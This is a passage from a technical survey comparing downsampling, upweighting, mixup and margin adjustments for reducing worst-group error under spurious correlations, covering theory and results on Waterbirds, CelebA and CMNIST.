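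Downsampling and upweighting miss this optimum because they minimize the average squared error over balanced groups rather than the error of the worst group. Waterbirds score 1.5 higher than landbirds on the second coordinate, so giving it a small weight lowers the average error but raises the error for waterbirds on water. Downsampling makes 80 percent of the correction from c = 0 to c = 0.375, and mixup with α = 2 makes 57 percent of it.

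Without orthogonality, ERM can beat all three remedies. The numerator of c in its general formula is 1 − 4π₀ + 2π₀(1 − 2π₀)r, and c equals r/‖Δ_C‖² exactly when 1 − 4π₀ = r/‖Δ_C‖². In this example that happens when each minority group has a share of 5/32, or 15.6 percent. ERM then has a WGE of 9.7 percent, against 12.6 percent for exact balance, because the remaining correlation between bird and background happens to supply the missing part of the correction. This depends on the sign of r, since with r = −6 the same correlation would push c in the wrong direction.

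### Finite samples

Welfert and colleagues give four bounds on the squared distance between the fitted layer and the ideal one, including the p/n and p/n_min rates discussed earlier:

| Method | Order of the bound |
|---|---|
| ERM and upweighting | p/n |
| Downsampling | p/n_min |
| Cross-domain mixup | p log(n)/n + p/n_min |

The downsampling bound is the ERM bound with 4n_min examples in place of n, and the mixup bound comes from Yao and colleagues. With fixed group shares, the mixup bound shrinks more slowly than the others by a factor of log(n), but mixup did not converge more slowly in the simulations.

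The upweighting bound omits a constant that can be large because it depends on the size of the weights. With π₀ = 1/64, each minority-group example has weight 16 and each majority-group example has weight 0.52. The effective sample size is then about n/8.3, even though the bound has the same order as the one for ERM. The omitted constant grows roughly like 1/(8π₀) as the minority groups become rarer. Downsampling keeps n/16 examples, so the effective sample size under upweighting is only 1.94 times as large. With two equally small minority groups, this ratio is 2(1 − 2π₀), which is always less than 2.

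An exact result for a simpler case supports this reading. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study two Gaussian classes without domains, with means at distance s on either side of the origin and a rare class of share π₊. They let the number of features and the number of examples grow together at a fixed ratio δ = p/n. For a last layer with squared-error loss, the worst-class error under both remedies is

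Φ( −s²√(1 − Δ) / √(Δ + s²) )

where Δ measures the cost of limited data:

- upweighting: Δ = δ/(4π₊) + δ/(4(1 − π₊))
- downsampling: Δ = δ/(2π₊)

The upweighting formula assumes that the weight is chosen to equalize the two class errors, which makes it somewhat larger than the inverse-frequency weight. Its Δ is exactly the number of features divided by the effective sample size of inverse-frequency weighting. Both versions of Δ grow without limit as π₊ shrinks, which a bound of p/n does not show. The Δ for upweighting is always more than half of the Δ for downsampling.

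With s = 2, a rare class that makes up 20 percent of the examples, and five examples per feature, the formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5 percent for upweighting and 9.1 percent for downsampling. With unlimited data, both errors would be 2.3 percent. The two methods can therefore differ considerably when examples are scarce relative to features, even though they tie in theory.

The simulations of Welfert and colleagues have only two features, so the gap closes quickly. They set π₀ = 1/64 and chose shifts for which the formulas above give a WGE of 0.3 percent for the remedies and 18.6 percent for ERM. They trained ten times on each of ten generated datasets. All three remedies converged to the same WGE, below that of ERM, but at very small n downsampling did worse than upweighting and mixup. Welfert and colleagues suggest that this is because downsampling discards data. At n = 640, for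 example, it would keep about 40 points. In another simulation, with n fixed at 10,000, the WGE of the remedies hardly changed as π₀ varied. As π₀ approached ¼, the WGE of ERM fell to the same level.

### Three image datasets

Welfert and colleagues also tested the methods in 2024 on CelebA, Waterbirds and CMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colours. The CMNIST task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The domain is the colour, which matches the class for 90 percent of the digits. For each dataset, they trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the training set and then refitted its last layer on the validation set. They replaced the squared error used in the theory with logistic loss and a strong penalty on the absolute values of the weights. The ERM column shows results for retraining without balancing.

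| WGE, mean ± standard deviation over 10 runs | Downsampling | Upweighting | Cross-domain mixup | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 7.0 ± 0.4% | 5.4 ± 0.0% | 6.2 ± 0.4% | 9.1 ± 0.0% |
| CelebA | 19.3 ± 3.1% | 21.7 ± 0.0% | 22.9 ± 1.5% | 56.7 ± 0.0% |
| Waterbirds | 9.9 ± 0.8% | 10.0 ± 0.0% | 10.0 ± 0.7% | 14.5 ± 0.0% |

The remedies perform similarly and beat ERM on all three datasets, as the theory predicts. But the standard deviations reflect only the randomness within each method. Upweighting and ERM have none, so their standard deviations are zero, even though a different test set would give different errors. On CelebA, upweighting misclassifies 39 of the 180 blond men in the test set and ERM misclassifies 102. The gap between downsampling and mixup is about six images.

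The clearest evidence for balancing comes from CelebA, where it lowers worst-group error by 34 points or more compared with ERM. The validation set has 182 blond men among 19,867 portraits, so downsampling every group to that size keeps 728 portraits, and the result depends heavily on which ones. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* reports that averaging ten layers, each fitted to a downsampled subset, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 84.1 to 87.3 percent and cut its standard deviation from 3.3 to 0.5 points. Averaging recovers some of the information that a single subset discards, but requires fitting the layer ten times.

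CMNIST comes closest to the assumed group shares, with two nearly equal classes and minority groups of about 5 percent each. Upweighting has the lowest error there, which fits its larger effective sample size. But it beats downsampling by only 1.6 points, and each error rate has a standard error of about 0.9 points because the minority groups in the test set have only 700 to 800 digits each.

The Waterbirds results provide little evidence about spurious correlation. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water in the validation set, and 133 waterbirds on each background. The background is therefore already uninformative about the class in the data used to train the new layer, and only the classes are unbalanced. The upweighting factor for waterbirds is 2.25, compared with 21.4 for waterbirds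 on land in the training set. The three remedies have little room to differ because there is so little imbalance left to correct.

The result for mixup on this dataset is harder to explain. Cross-domain mixup, as Welfert and colleagues define it, keeps the class shares the same, so on this validation set it does not change any of the four group shares. Yet its worst-group error was 10.0 percent, compared with 14.5 percent for ERM. Either the blending itself helped, perhaps by reducing noise in the features, or the implementation also balanced the classes.

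Hill and colleagues avoided the problem by refitting the last layer on 20 percent of the Waterbirds training set, where the correlation is intact. Without balancing, retraining gave no clear gain over ordinary training on any of the four benchmarks. They concluded that last-layer retraining works mainly because the held-out data are better balanced.

Their results also qualify the tie. On CelebA, group-balanced retraining with downsampling consistently beat retraining with upsampling or upweighting, however they had first trained the network. They fitted the layer by stochastic gradient descent without an explicit penalty, whereas Welfert and colleagues used a strong penalty. Two methods with the same expected loss can therefore still perform differently depending on how the layer is fitted.

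## Networks that fit every training example: why upweighting can fail

Upweighting sets how much each training error adds to the loss. When a model cannot classify every example correctly, these weights influence which errors it makes. An overparameterized model can fit all the examples, so it does not have to accept errors on some to avoid errors on others. Many different models then bring the training loss close to zero, and the training algorithm determines which of them results. Downsampling and upweighting still have the same expected loss, but they can produce different models.

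With squared error, upweighting can fail because a model that fits every label exactly has zero loss however the examples are weighted. Logistic loss, the usual choice for classifiers, never quite reaches zero, so the argument takes a few more steps.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that each image has two features. The first measures how much the bird looks like a waterbird, and the second how much the background looks like water. The training set has 21 waterbirds:

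| Waterbirds | Number | Features |
|---|---|---|
| on water, easy to see | 19 | (3, 1) |
| on water, hard to see | 1 | (1, 3) |
| on land | 1 | (3, −1) |

There are also 21 landbirds, which mirror these with both signs reversed. A linear classifier gives an image the score wᵀx and predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive. The classifier needs no intercept because the classes mirror each other. The margin m of an example is wᵀx if it is a waterbird and −wᵀx if it is a landbird, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. Group-balanced upweighting gives each minority example 20 times the weight of a majority example.

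Training with logistic loss then works as follows:

1. The loss on an example with weight c is c × log(1 + exp(−m)). Once every margin is positive, doubling w doubles all the margins and lowers every loss. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite w, and gradient descent keeps making w longer.
2. Write w = Ru, where R is its length and u its direction. Only u affects the predictions. For large margins the loss is close to c × exp(−Rm), where m is now the margin for w of length 1.
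3. This equals exp(−R(m − log(c)/R)), so a weight of c has the same effect as reducing the margin by log(c)/R. A weight ratio of 20 corresponds to a margin difference of about 3/R, which shrinks to nothing as w grows.
4. When R is large, the examples with the smallest margin account for almost all the loss. The direction therefore approaches the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, which is the maximum-margin classifier.

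In the example, this classifier points along (2, 1). It gives a margin of √5, or about 2.24, to both the hard-to-see waterbird on water and the waterbird on land. No direction gives both a larger margin, because the average of the two margins is uᵀ(2, 1), which is at most √5.

Downsampling keeps one majority image per class. In 90 percent of draws it discards both hard-to-see birds, which leaves waterbirds at (3, 1) and (3, −1) and their mirror images. The maximum-margin classifier for these points has direction (1, 0), so it gives the background no weight. In the other draws at least one hard-to-see bird remains, and the direction is still (2, 1).

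The table shows the weight on the background divided by the weight on the bird for the classifier with the lowest loss at each length. These ratios use exp(−m) in place of the logistic loss and are for the case where downsampling discards both hard-to-see birds.

| Length of w | Equal weights | Upweighting | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0 |
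| 100 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A new waterbird that is hard to see against a forest might be at (1, −3). A classifier gets it right only if this ratio is below 1/3. The downsampled classifier always classifies it correctly, while the upweighted one does so at length 2 but not at length 5 or beyond.

Training with upsampling converges to the same maximum-margin boundary as training with upweighting. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an example a whole-number weight amounts to repeating it that many times, and copies do not move the boundary. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) likewise attributes the limited success of upweighting and oversampling in overparameterized models to the fact that neither changes this boundary.

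Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved the unweighted result for linear classifiers in 2018. Xu, Ye and Ruan extended it to weighted losses in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). After t steps, the classifier's distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant divided by log t. The weights affect the constant but not the limit. If the data are not fully separable, however, the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that fits the inseparable examples.

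Convergence at a rate of 1/log t is extremely slow. With a step size of 1 and the average loss, w in the example reaches length 5 after tens of thousands of steps but length 20 only after about 10¹⁹. In practice, training may end while the weights on the training examples still affect the linear classifier.

### Weights that fade during training

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) tested whether weights also lose their effect in ordinary neural networks. Byrd and Lipton trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with loss weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relation to the weights.

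Networks trained with different weightings also came to label individual images similarly. For each of 17 weightings, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine training runs. On average, 82 percent of the weightings agreed on the label of a test image. Runs with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78 percent of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because voting removes some of the randomness, but they suggest that the weighting mattered little by the end of training.

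Removing images of one class from the training set made the networks assign more test images to the other class. Weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. The networks' predictions therefore depended on which examples were in the training set, but hardly at all on how those examples were weighted.

These experiments concerned classes and measured the share of predictions, not worst-group error. One exception to their results was a residual network with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. The weights still had an effect on this network after 1,000 passes, but the effect vanished without batch normalization. Byrd and Lipton could not identify the mechanism.

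### Larger models with higher worst-group error

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested group-balanced upweighting on models of increasing size. For CelebA, they trained a ten-layer image network and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed, pretrained network, computed up to 10,000 random combinations of its features, and fitted an unregularized logistic regression to them.

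| Upweighted model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large widths | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all examples | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell on both datasets as the models got larger. But test error rose for the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though the large models classified every training example in these groups correctly.

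Ordinary training had high worst-group error at every model size, above 50 percent on CelebA and about 44 percent on Waterbirds. So upweighting helped small models a lot, but most or all of that benefit disappeared in models that could fit every training example.

To find out which properties of the data cause this, Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 examples, each with 100 core features and 100 spurious ones. They coded both class and domain as 1 or −1. Each core feature is the class plus noise with variance 100, and each spurious feature is the domain plus noise with variance 1. The ratio of the core variance to the spurious variance is the spurious-core information ratio, and a high value means that the domain is easier to detect than the class. The domain matched the class in 90 percent of the examples.

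The best upweighted model was again a small one, with a WGE of 28.5 percent, while large models levelled off at around 55 percent. Three changes to the data test the explanation:

- When they replaced the spurious features with noise that carried no information about the domain, a large model had the lowest WGE.
- When the domain matched the class in only half of the examples, large models did better than all the small ones.
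- When the information ratio was below 1, larger models no longer had higher WGE than small ones.

Size therefore does harm only when minority groups are rare and the domain is easy to detect. Neither condition was enough alone.

### The cost of memorizing

Sagawa and colleagues explain these results by how many examples a model has to memorize. Memorizing an example means using its own random details to fit it, which does not help with any other example.

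By a rough count, a model fitting the synthetic data has to memorize fewer examples if it predicts the class from the domain than if it uses the core features. The average of the 100 core features equals the class plus noise with variance 1, so a rule based on it is wrong for about 16 percent of examples, and a model that uses this rule must memorize about 480 of the 3,000. The average of the spurious features identifies the domain almost perfectly, so a model that predicts the class from the domain must memorize only the 300 minority examples. If the groups were balanced, using the domain would require memorizing 1,500 examples, more than using the core features would.

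The cost is the length of w. The maximum-margin classifier is also the shortest w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, up to rescaling. To turn the count into a proof, Sagawa and colleagues use one core feature, one spurious feature and a very large number N of noise features. With so many dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to w therefore changes the score of that example and of practically no other, but every such addition makes w longer. They establish two bounds:

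- Some classifier that uses the spurious feature and not the core feature fits all the data with a squared length of at most a constant plus a multiple of n_min, the number of minority examples.
- Every classifier that uses the core feature and not the spurious one has a squared length of at least a multiple of n, the total number of examples.

When n_min is small enough relative to n, the shortest classifier relies on the spurious feature. The full proof also covers classifiers that use both the core and spurious features, and shows that the maximum-margin classifier has a WGE of at least 2/3. Without the noise features, an upweighted classifier has a WGE below 1/4 as the amount of data goes to infinity.

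The proof requires extreme conditions. At most one example in 2,001 may belong to a minority group, and there must be at least 100 minority examples, so the dataset needs more than 200,000 examples in total. In Waterbirds, the two minority groups make up 5 percent of 4,795 images. The theorem proves that the failure can happen, but the evidence for data closer to Waterbirds comes from the simulations.

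The argument also assumes that models rely on the spurious feature because it is less noisy. Sagawa and colleagues note that a model could rely on it for another reason, for example because recognizing a forest takes a simpler function than recognizing a waterbird.

### Discarding more than 95 percent of the data

If models fail to use the core features because doing so would require memorizing majority examples, removing those examples should help. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by downsampling, which left 3.4 percent of CelebA and under 5 percent of Waterbirds. After downsampling, larger models had lower average error and lower WGE on both image datasets and the synthetic data.

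| CelebA model | Average test error | WGE |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, upweighting | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large network, downsampling | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The large network thus matched the small one in average error and had a much lower WGE, with about 5,500 training images instead of 162,770. It made 500 passes through its training set, compared with 50 for the upweighted networks, but still processed only a third as many images, counting repeats.

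The effective sample size favours upweighting, so it does not predict this result. Effective sample size matters when a model trades off errors to minimize a weighted average. Once a model fits every example, the majority images that upweighting retains can do harm, because each one still constrains the decision boundary.

### Restoring the effect of the weights

L2 regularization, or weight decay, penalizes the squared length of w, which prevents w from growing indefinitely. In the two-dimensional example, this amounts to stopping at one of the upper rows of the table, where upweighting still reduces reliance on the background. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization restored some of the effect of the example weights, but that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training without penalizing length, did not.

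Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on their CelebA networks from 0.0001 to 0.1. The large upweighted networks then had a much lower worst-group error, but they no longer fitted every training example and their average error rose. The learning rate was also 100 times lower, so the penalty was not the only difference. The Waterbirds models isolate the penalty's effect better because the logistic regression ran until it converged. With 10,000 random features, upweighting achieved its lowest worst-group error under a strong penalty that left some training errors. Ordinary training did poorly and downsampling did fairly well at almost any penalty strength.

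This fits the difference in the last-layer experiments, where upweighting matched downsampling under the strong penalty used by Welfert and colleagues but did worse on CelebA without one. It also makes upweighting harder to use, because the effect of a weight depends on the strength of the penalty. Byrd and Lipton object that the right strength can't be worked out from the definition of the weights.

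Early stopping also keeps w short, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, give a second reason why weighting the examples helps early in training. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ordinary training, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, the common from the rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it separated all four by about step 70.

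They explain this with a simplified model, a two-layer linear network with squared error. If the common classes have r times as many examples as the rare ones, the network learns to tell common classes apart about √r times as fast as rare ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency make the speeds equal. Training with or without the weights ends with the same solution, so the weights change only the order of learning. The digit results are for training examples and concern classes rather than groups, so they do not directly show an improvement in worst-group error.

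Wang and colleagues change the loss instead. They argue that weights lose their effect because the loss decreases exponentially as the margin grows, and propose a loss that decreases like 1/m^α for large margins. A weight c then gives c/(Rm)^α. This has the same effect as dividing the margin by c^(1/α), at any length R, so the weight keeps its influence. Gradient descent on a separable dataset tends to the direction that minimizes

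Σ cᵢ / mᵢ^α

where the margins mᵢ are those for w of length 1. In the two-dimensional example with α = 1, the ratio of the background weight to the bird weight tends to 0.38 with equal weights and 0.10 with upweighting. The upweighted classifier is then right about the new waterbird in the forest, however long training continues.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the new loss can reduce test error to zero in a setting where the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8. If one class is τ times as common as the other, their proof requires giving each example from the rarer class a weight of about τ³, rather than the usual τ.

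The CelebA experiment trained a pretrained network on a 2 percent subset of the training set, containing 33 blond men, until the network fitted every example.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, mean ± standard error |
|---|---|
| Standard loss, no weights | 43.1 ± 2.9% |
| Standard loss, upweighting | 43.1 ± 2.9% |
| Polynomial loss, tuned weights | 53.3 ± 1.5% |
| Standard loss, group DRO | 60.4 ± 2.4% |
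| Polynomial loss, group DRO | 66.5 ± 1.9% |
| Standard loss, downsampling | 72.1 ± 8.6% |

Upweighting had an effect with the polynomial loss, but downsampling to 132 images did best on the worst group. The downsampling results varied widely between runs. Early stopping also worked better than the polynomial loss in one comparison. On a test set with equal-sized groups, early stopping raised the average accuracy of upweighting with the standard loss from 79.3 to 84.9 percent, while the polynomial loss with squared weights reached 82.7 percent after full training.

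Downsampling did not help in their other experiment, which had ten cats for every dog. Its average accuracy on balanced test data was 58.5 percent, compared with 60.5 percent for ordinary training and 67.3 percent for the tuned polynomial loss. These networks were not pretrained, so the roughly 800 images left after downsampling may have been too few to learn from.

### Weights on margins instead of losses

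Requiring larger margins for minority examples also preserves the effect of weights. If the two minority points in the two-dimensional example must have three times the margin of the others, the best direction is exactly (1, 0), and no data has to be discarded.

Lai and Muthukumar (2024) analyse a version of this idea in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators*. They combine the groups into a majority, in which domain and class agree, and a minority, in which domain and class conflict. For minority examples, they replace the labels 1 and −1 with larger target scores, and they choose the shortest w that fits every target exactly. Their data are Gaussian, with at least as many features as examples and a class signal at least as strong as the domain signal.

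For each of these groups they prove upper and lower bounds on the error that match up to constants. When the two signals are equally strong, the error of a group behaves like

exp(−C S² k / d)

where S is the squared length of the group's mean, d is the number of features and C is a constant. The number k depends on the group sizes n_b and the targets:

- with equal targets, k = n_b²/n
- with targets inversely proportional to group size, k = n_maj × n_min / n for both groups

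With 190 majority and 10 minority examples, equal targets give k = 180.5 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority. Adjusted targets give 9.5 for both. This multiplies the minority's k by 19 and divides the majority's by 19, so the method trades average accuracy for worst-group accuracy.

Applying the first formula to a downsampled set with 10 examples in each group gives k = 5. Keeping all the data and adjusting the targets therefore improves k by a factor of 1.9, and this factor is always below 2. The bounds don't specify the constant C, so we cannot tell from them whether this advantage is real. Lai and Muthukumar also prove that a squared-length penalty affects only the constants, although a stronger penalty did reduce WGE in their simulations.

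Adjusting margins by class has a more limited effect. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, study maximum-margin classifiers for two Gaussian classes without domains. On new data, the scores of each class follow a bell curve. On the training data, they follow the same curve, except that every score on the wrong side of the margin moves exactly onto the margin. Moving the scores of a rare class adds little to the total movement because there are few of them, so the boundary ends up too close to that class. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a rare class of 15 percent, more than half of the rare training examples lay exactly on the margin.

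Lyu and colleagues prove that requiring a larger margin for the rare class shifts the decision boundary without changing its direction. A shift of the right size makes the error rates of the two classes equal. When the signals are moderately strong and the imbalance is severe, this shift can reduce the error on the rare class from almost 100 percent to almost zero.

Such a shift cannot correct reliance on the background. The direction (2, 1) misclassifies both the new waterbird in the forest, at (1, −3), and its mirror image, a landbird on water at (−1, 3). Shifting the boundary to correct one of these errors makes the other worse. Margins that depend on the group can rotate the boundary, but they require domain labels.

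### How close trained networks come to the limit

The strongest results on maximum margins concern linear classifiers. For deeper networks, Xu and colleagues prove that the smallest margin, relative to the length of the parameter vector, approaches its maximum as the penalty shrinks to zero, regardless of the example weights. They assume that scaling all parameters by a common factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor, which excludes networks with bias terms. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) proves a similar result for a class of very wide networks, though the example weights may still affect which solution training reaches if several have the same maximum margin.

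Practical training usually stops long before this limit. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognize paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the data to stabilize, whereas developers typically used three or four. Last-layer retraining also approaches the maximum margin very slowly. Upweighting can therefore help in a short training run even if the model would eventually fit every example, but worst-group accuracy can collapse if fine-tuning continues.

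Upweighting can fail before a network converges to the maximum margin. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on CelebA for only 50 passes, with batch normalization and a small penalty, yet the large ones had a WGE above 60 percent. Zero training error in the smallest group is an earlier warning sign than convergence, because from then on the model can lower its loss on that group just by making its scores larger.

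## When discarding majority data gives a better boundary

In the earlier two-dimensional example, downsampling helped because it usually removed the one hard-to-see waterbird on water that fixed the position of the maximum-margin boundary. The larger a group is, the more likely it is to contain such a bird. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2023), Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues develop this idea into a theory of when extra majority examples do harm.

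### Larger samples reach further into the tail

Suppose each example has a single feature, with majority-class values scattered around −μ and minority-class values around μ, both with the same symmetric noise. If the training examples of the two classes do not overlap, the maximum-margin boundary is the midpoint between the largest majority value and the smallest minority value. By symmetry, a boundary at 0 has the lowest worst-class error.

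The largest of n draws of the noise is typically near U(n) = F⁻¹(1 − 1/n), where F is the noise's cumulative distribution function. The boundary is therefore near

½[(−μ + U(n_maj)) + (μ − U(n_min))] = ½[U(n_maj) − U(n_min)]

With standard normal noise, the farthest of 10,000 majority points towards the boundary is about 3.72 standard deviations from its class mean, and the farthest of 100 minority points is about 2.33 from its own, so the boundary moves about 0.70 towards the minority class. (The exact expected extremes are about 3.85 and 2.51, which give 0.67.) Downsampling the majority to 100 points makes the two distances equal and centres the boundary again. Upweighting the minority does not centre it, because the smallest minority value stays the same.

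The table keeps 100 minority points, sets μ = 4 and varies the size of the majority.

| Majority points | Typical reach | Boundary shift | Minority-class error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.33 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.38 | 0.015% |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.70 | 0.048% |
| 100,000 | 4.26 | 0.97 | 0.122% |

The relative harm is large, but all these errors are tiny because the classes must be far apart for so many points to be separable. Downsampling also centres the boundary only on average. With 100 points per class, the boundary's position has a standard deviation of about 0.3, and a boundary that far off centre has a worst-class error of 0.011 percent.

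Chaudhuri and colleagues assume separable data and let μ grow with the majority sample to keep the data separable. For Gaussian noise, they prove a lower bound on the worst-class error of ordinary training and an upper bound on the worst-class error of downsampling. With their constants, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound only when the majority is more than 16 million times as large as the minority. The theorem thus establishes that downsampling gives lower worst-class error in the limit, but the table is a better guide to the size of the effect.

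The result changes with uniform noise because it is bounded. If its standard deviation is 1, the bound is 1.73 from the mean. A sample of 100 points reaches about 1.70 and a sample of 10,000 about 1.73, so the boundary moves by only 0.017, and more majority data can hardly move it further.

Downsampling removes even this small bias, but the boundary is typically no closer to the centre. With an unlimited majority, the boundary's distance from the centre is half the gap between the most extreme minority point and the edge. After downsampling, it is half the absolute difference between two such gaps, one for each class. The gaps are almost exponentially distributed, and the absolute difference between two independent exponential variables has the same distribution as either one. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove the weaker result that, with a probability that stays above a positive constant, ordinary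 training does at least as well as downsampling.

They attribute the harm to "heavy tails", a term that can mislead because statisticians usually call Gaussian tails light. The relevant contrast is between noise that keeps spreading as the sample grows and noise that stops at an edge. Their theorems do not cover distributions that are heavy-tailed in the usual sense, such as the Pareto.

The harm also depends on the classifier using only the extreme points to set its boundary. If it instead put the boundary midway between the two class means, the boundary's standard deviation would be 0.050 with all 10,100 points and 0.071 with 200, so discarding data would make the boundary worse.

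The shift does not harm average error either. On a mixture with 100 majority examples for every minority example, the boundary with the lowest average error is shifted 0.58 from the centre towards the minority. The maximum-margin boundary, at 0.70, has about a fifth of the centred boundary's average error. Upweighting removes the shift caused by minimizing average error, but not the shift caused by the extreme examples.

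Lyu and colleagues propose a margin adjustment that can correct the second shift without discarding any data. In the example with 10,000 majority points, the minority-side margin would have to be about six times the majority-side margin.

### From a shifted boundary to a tilted one

When the imbalance is between groups instead of classes, the extra majority examples change the direction of the boundary. Chaudhuri and colleagues centre four groups with identical, spherically symmetric noise at (±μ, ±ψ), where the first coordinate depends on the class and the second on the domain. The two groups in which the signs agree have n_maj examples each, and the other two have n_min each. The classes are balanced, so by symmetry the boundary stays centred.

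Let θ be the angle by which the classifier's weight vector tilts towards the domain axis, and suppose that a group of n examples reaches U(n) in every direction. The smallest margins are then:

- majority groups: μ cos θ + ψ sin θ − U(n_maj)
- minority groups: μ cos θ − ψ sin θ − U(n_min)

With no tilt, majority examples lie closest to the boundary because the larger groups reach further. Tilting increases their margin and reduces that of the minority. The overall margin is largest where the two are equal:

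sin θ = [U(n_maj) − U(n_min)] / (2ψ)

The tilt stops earlier if it reaches tan θ = ψ/μ, the direction the classifier would take if there were no minority groups.

With Gaussian noise, μ = 4, ψ = 3 and groups of 10,000 and 100, sin θ is 0.23, and the domain gets about a quarter as much weight as the class feature. Worst-group error rises from 0.003 percent to 0.070 percent. Downsampling every group to 100 makes the expected tilt zero.

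Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the classifier tilts fully toward the domain signal, and that downsampling then has a lower WGE, if the difference in reach is greater than 2ψ plus some small terms. For Gaussian groups where n_min is the square root of n_maj, as here, this demanding condition requires ψ to be less than about 12 percent of μ. The theorem therefore covers weak domain signals, whereas the calculation above concerns a strong signal, toward which the classifier tilts only partly. For uniform noise, they prove that the classifier converges to the direction that ignores the domain, with or without downsampling.

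A 2023 study tested the theory on Waterbirds and CelebA. It fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with ordinary training, then refitted the last layer on group-balanced subsets. It ran the refit once with all 2,048 features and once with only the first four principal components, which are the directions along which the features vary most and explain about 99 percent of the variance.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Downsampling |
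|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all features | 63% | 88% |
| Waterbirds, four components | 66% | 89% |
| CelebA, all features | 36% | 83% |
| CelebA, four components | 40% | 83% |

The gain persists in four dimensions, where the theory applies best, and histograms of the main components have visible tails. But the Gaussian model of Welfert and colleagues also predicts that downsampling will beat ordinary training, and it does not require separable data or depend on extremes. A comparison with upweighting would help to tell the two explanations apart, since upweighting should match downsampling under the Gaussian model but not under the extreme-value account. Chaudhuri and colleagues did not run this comparison. Hill and colleagues did in 2025 and found that downsampling beat upweighting on CelebA, which fits the extreme-value account, although they did not examine the tails.

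### How far the minority sample limits every method

An adjusted margin or a different loss might use the surplus majority data better than a maximum-margin classifier does. In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) ask how much any method could gain from that data.

Excess risk is a classifier's error above that of the best possible classifier, measured here on test data drawn equally from a majority and a minority group. The minimax excess risk is the excess risk that the best algorithm achieves on the hardest distributions the assumptions allow. In this setting, each example has one feature between 0 and 1, and the algorithm knows each example's group.

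They first treat each class as a group. The only assumption about the two class densities is that they are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that they change by no more than the distance between two points. Every algorithm then has a worst-case excess risk of at least

1 / (600 n_min^(1/3))

The result does not depend on the size of the majority. With unlimited majority data, an algorithm could estimate the majority density exactly, but the right prediction at a point depends on whether the majority or the minority density is higher there. Only minority examples provide information about the minority density.

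Downsampling attains this rate with a very simple classifier. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into K equal bins and predicts the more common label in each bin of the downsampled data. Two kinds of error matter:

1. The densities can change by up to 1/K within a bin, so using one prediction for the whole bin costs an error of order 1/K.
2. Each bin contains about n_min/K examples from each class, so the estimated densities have random errors of order √(K/n_min).

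The two error terms are equal when K is about n_min^(1/3), which gives a total error of order n_min^(−1/3). Halving the excess risk therefore takes eight times as many minority examples.

"Optimal" here means optimal up to a constant factor. For the 56 waterbirds on land, the lower bound is 0.04 percentage points, which rules out very little in practice. A method that used the surplus to double its effective sample size would reduce the error by about a fifth without changing the rate. The result is therefore compatible with upweighting's advantage in effective sample size, which is less than a factor of two with two groups.

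Chatterji and colleagues also trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using weighted losses and early stopping. They started with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs and set aside a fifth of these images for validation. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points, while adding only cats left it unchanged or lowered it. Adding both in a ratio of five to one gained less than 2 points over adding the dogs alone. The networks were small and trained from scratch, and the imbalance was between classes.

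### Overlap between the groups

The conclusion changes when the groups share the same relation between features and label and differ only in which feature values are common. Majority examples are then informative wherever the two groups overlap. Chatterji and colleagues define the overlap τ as one minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups assign to any set of feature values. The overlap is 0 if the groups share no feature values and 1 if their distributions are identical. If the probability of each label is again 1-Lipschitz in the feature, the lower bound becomes

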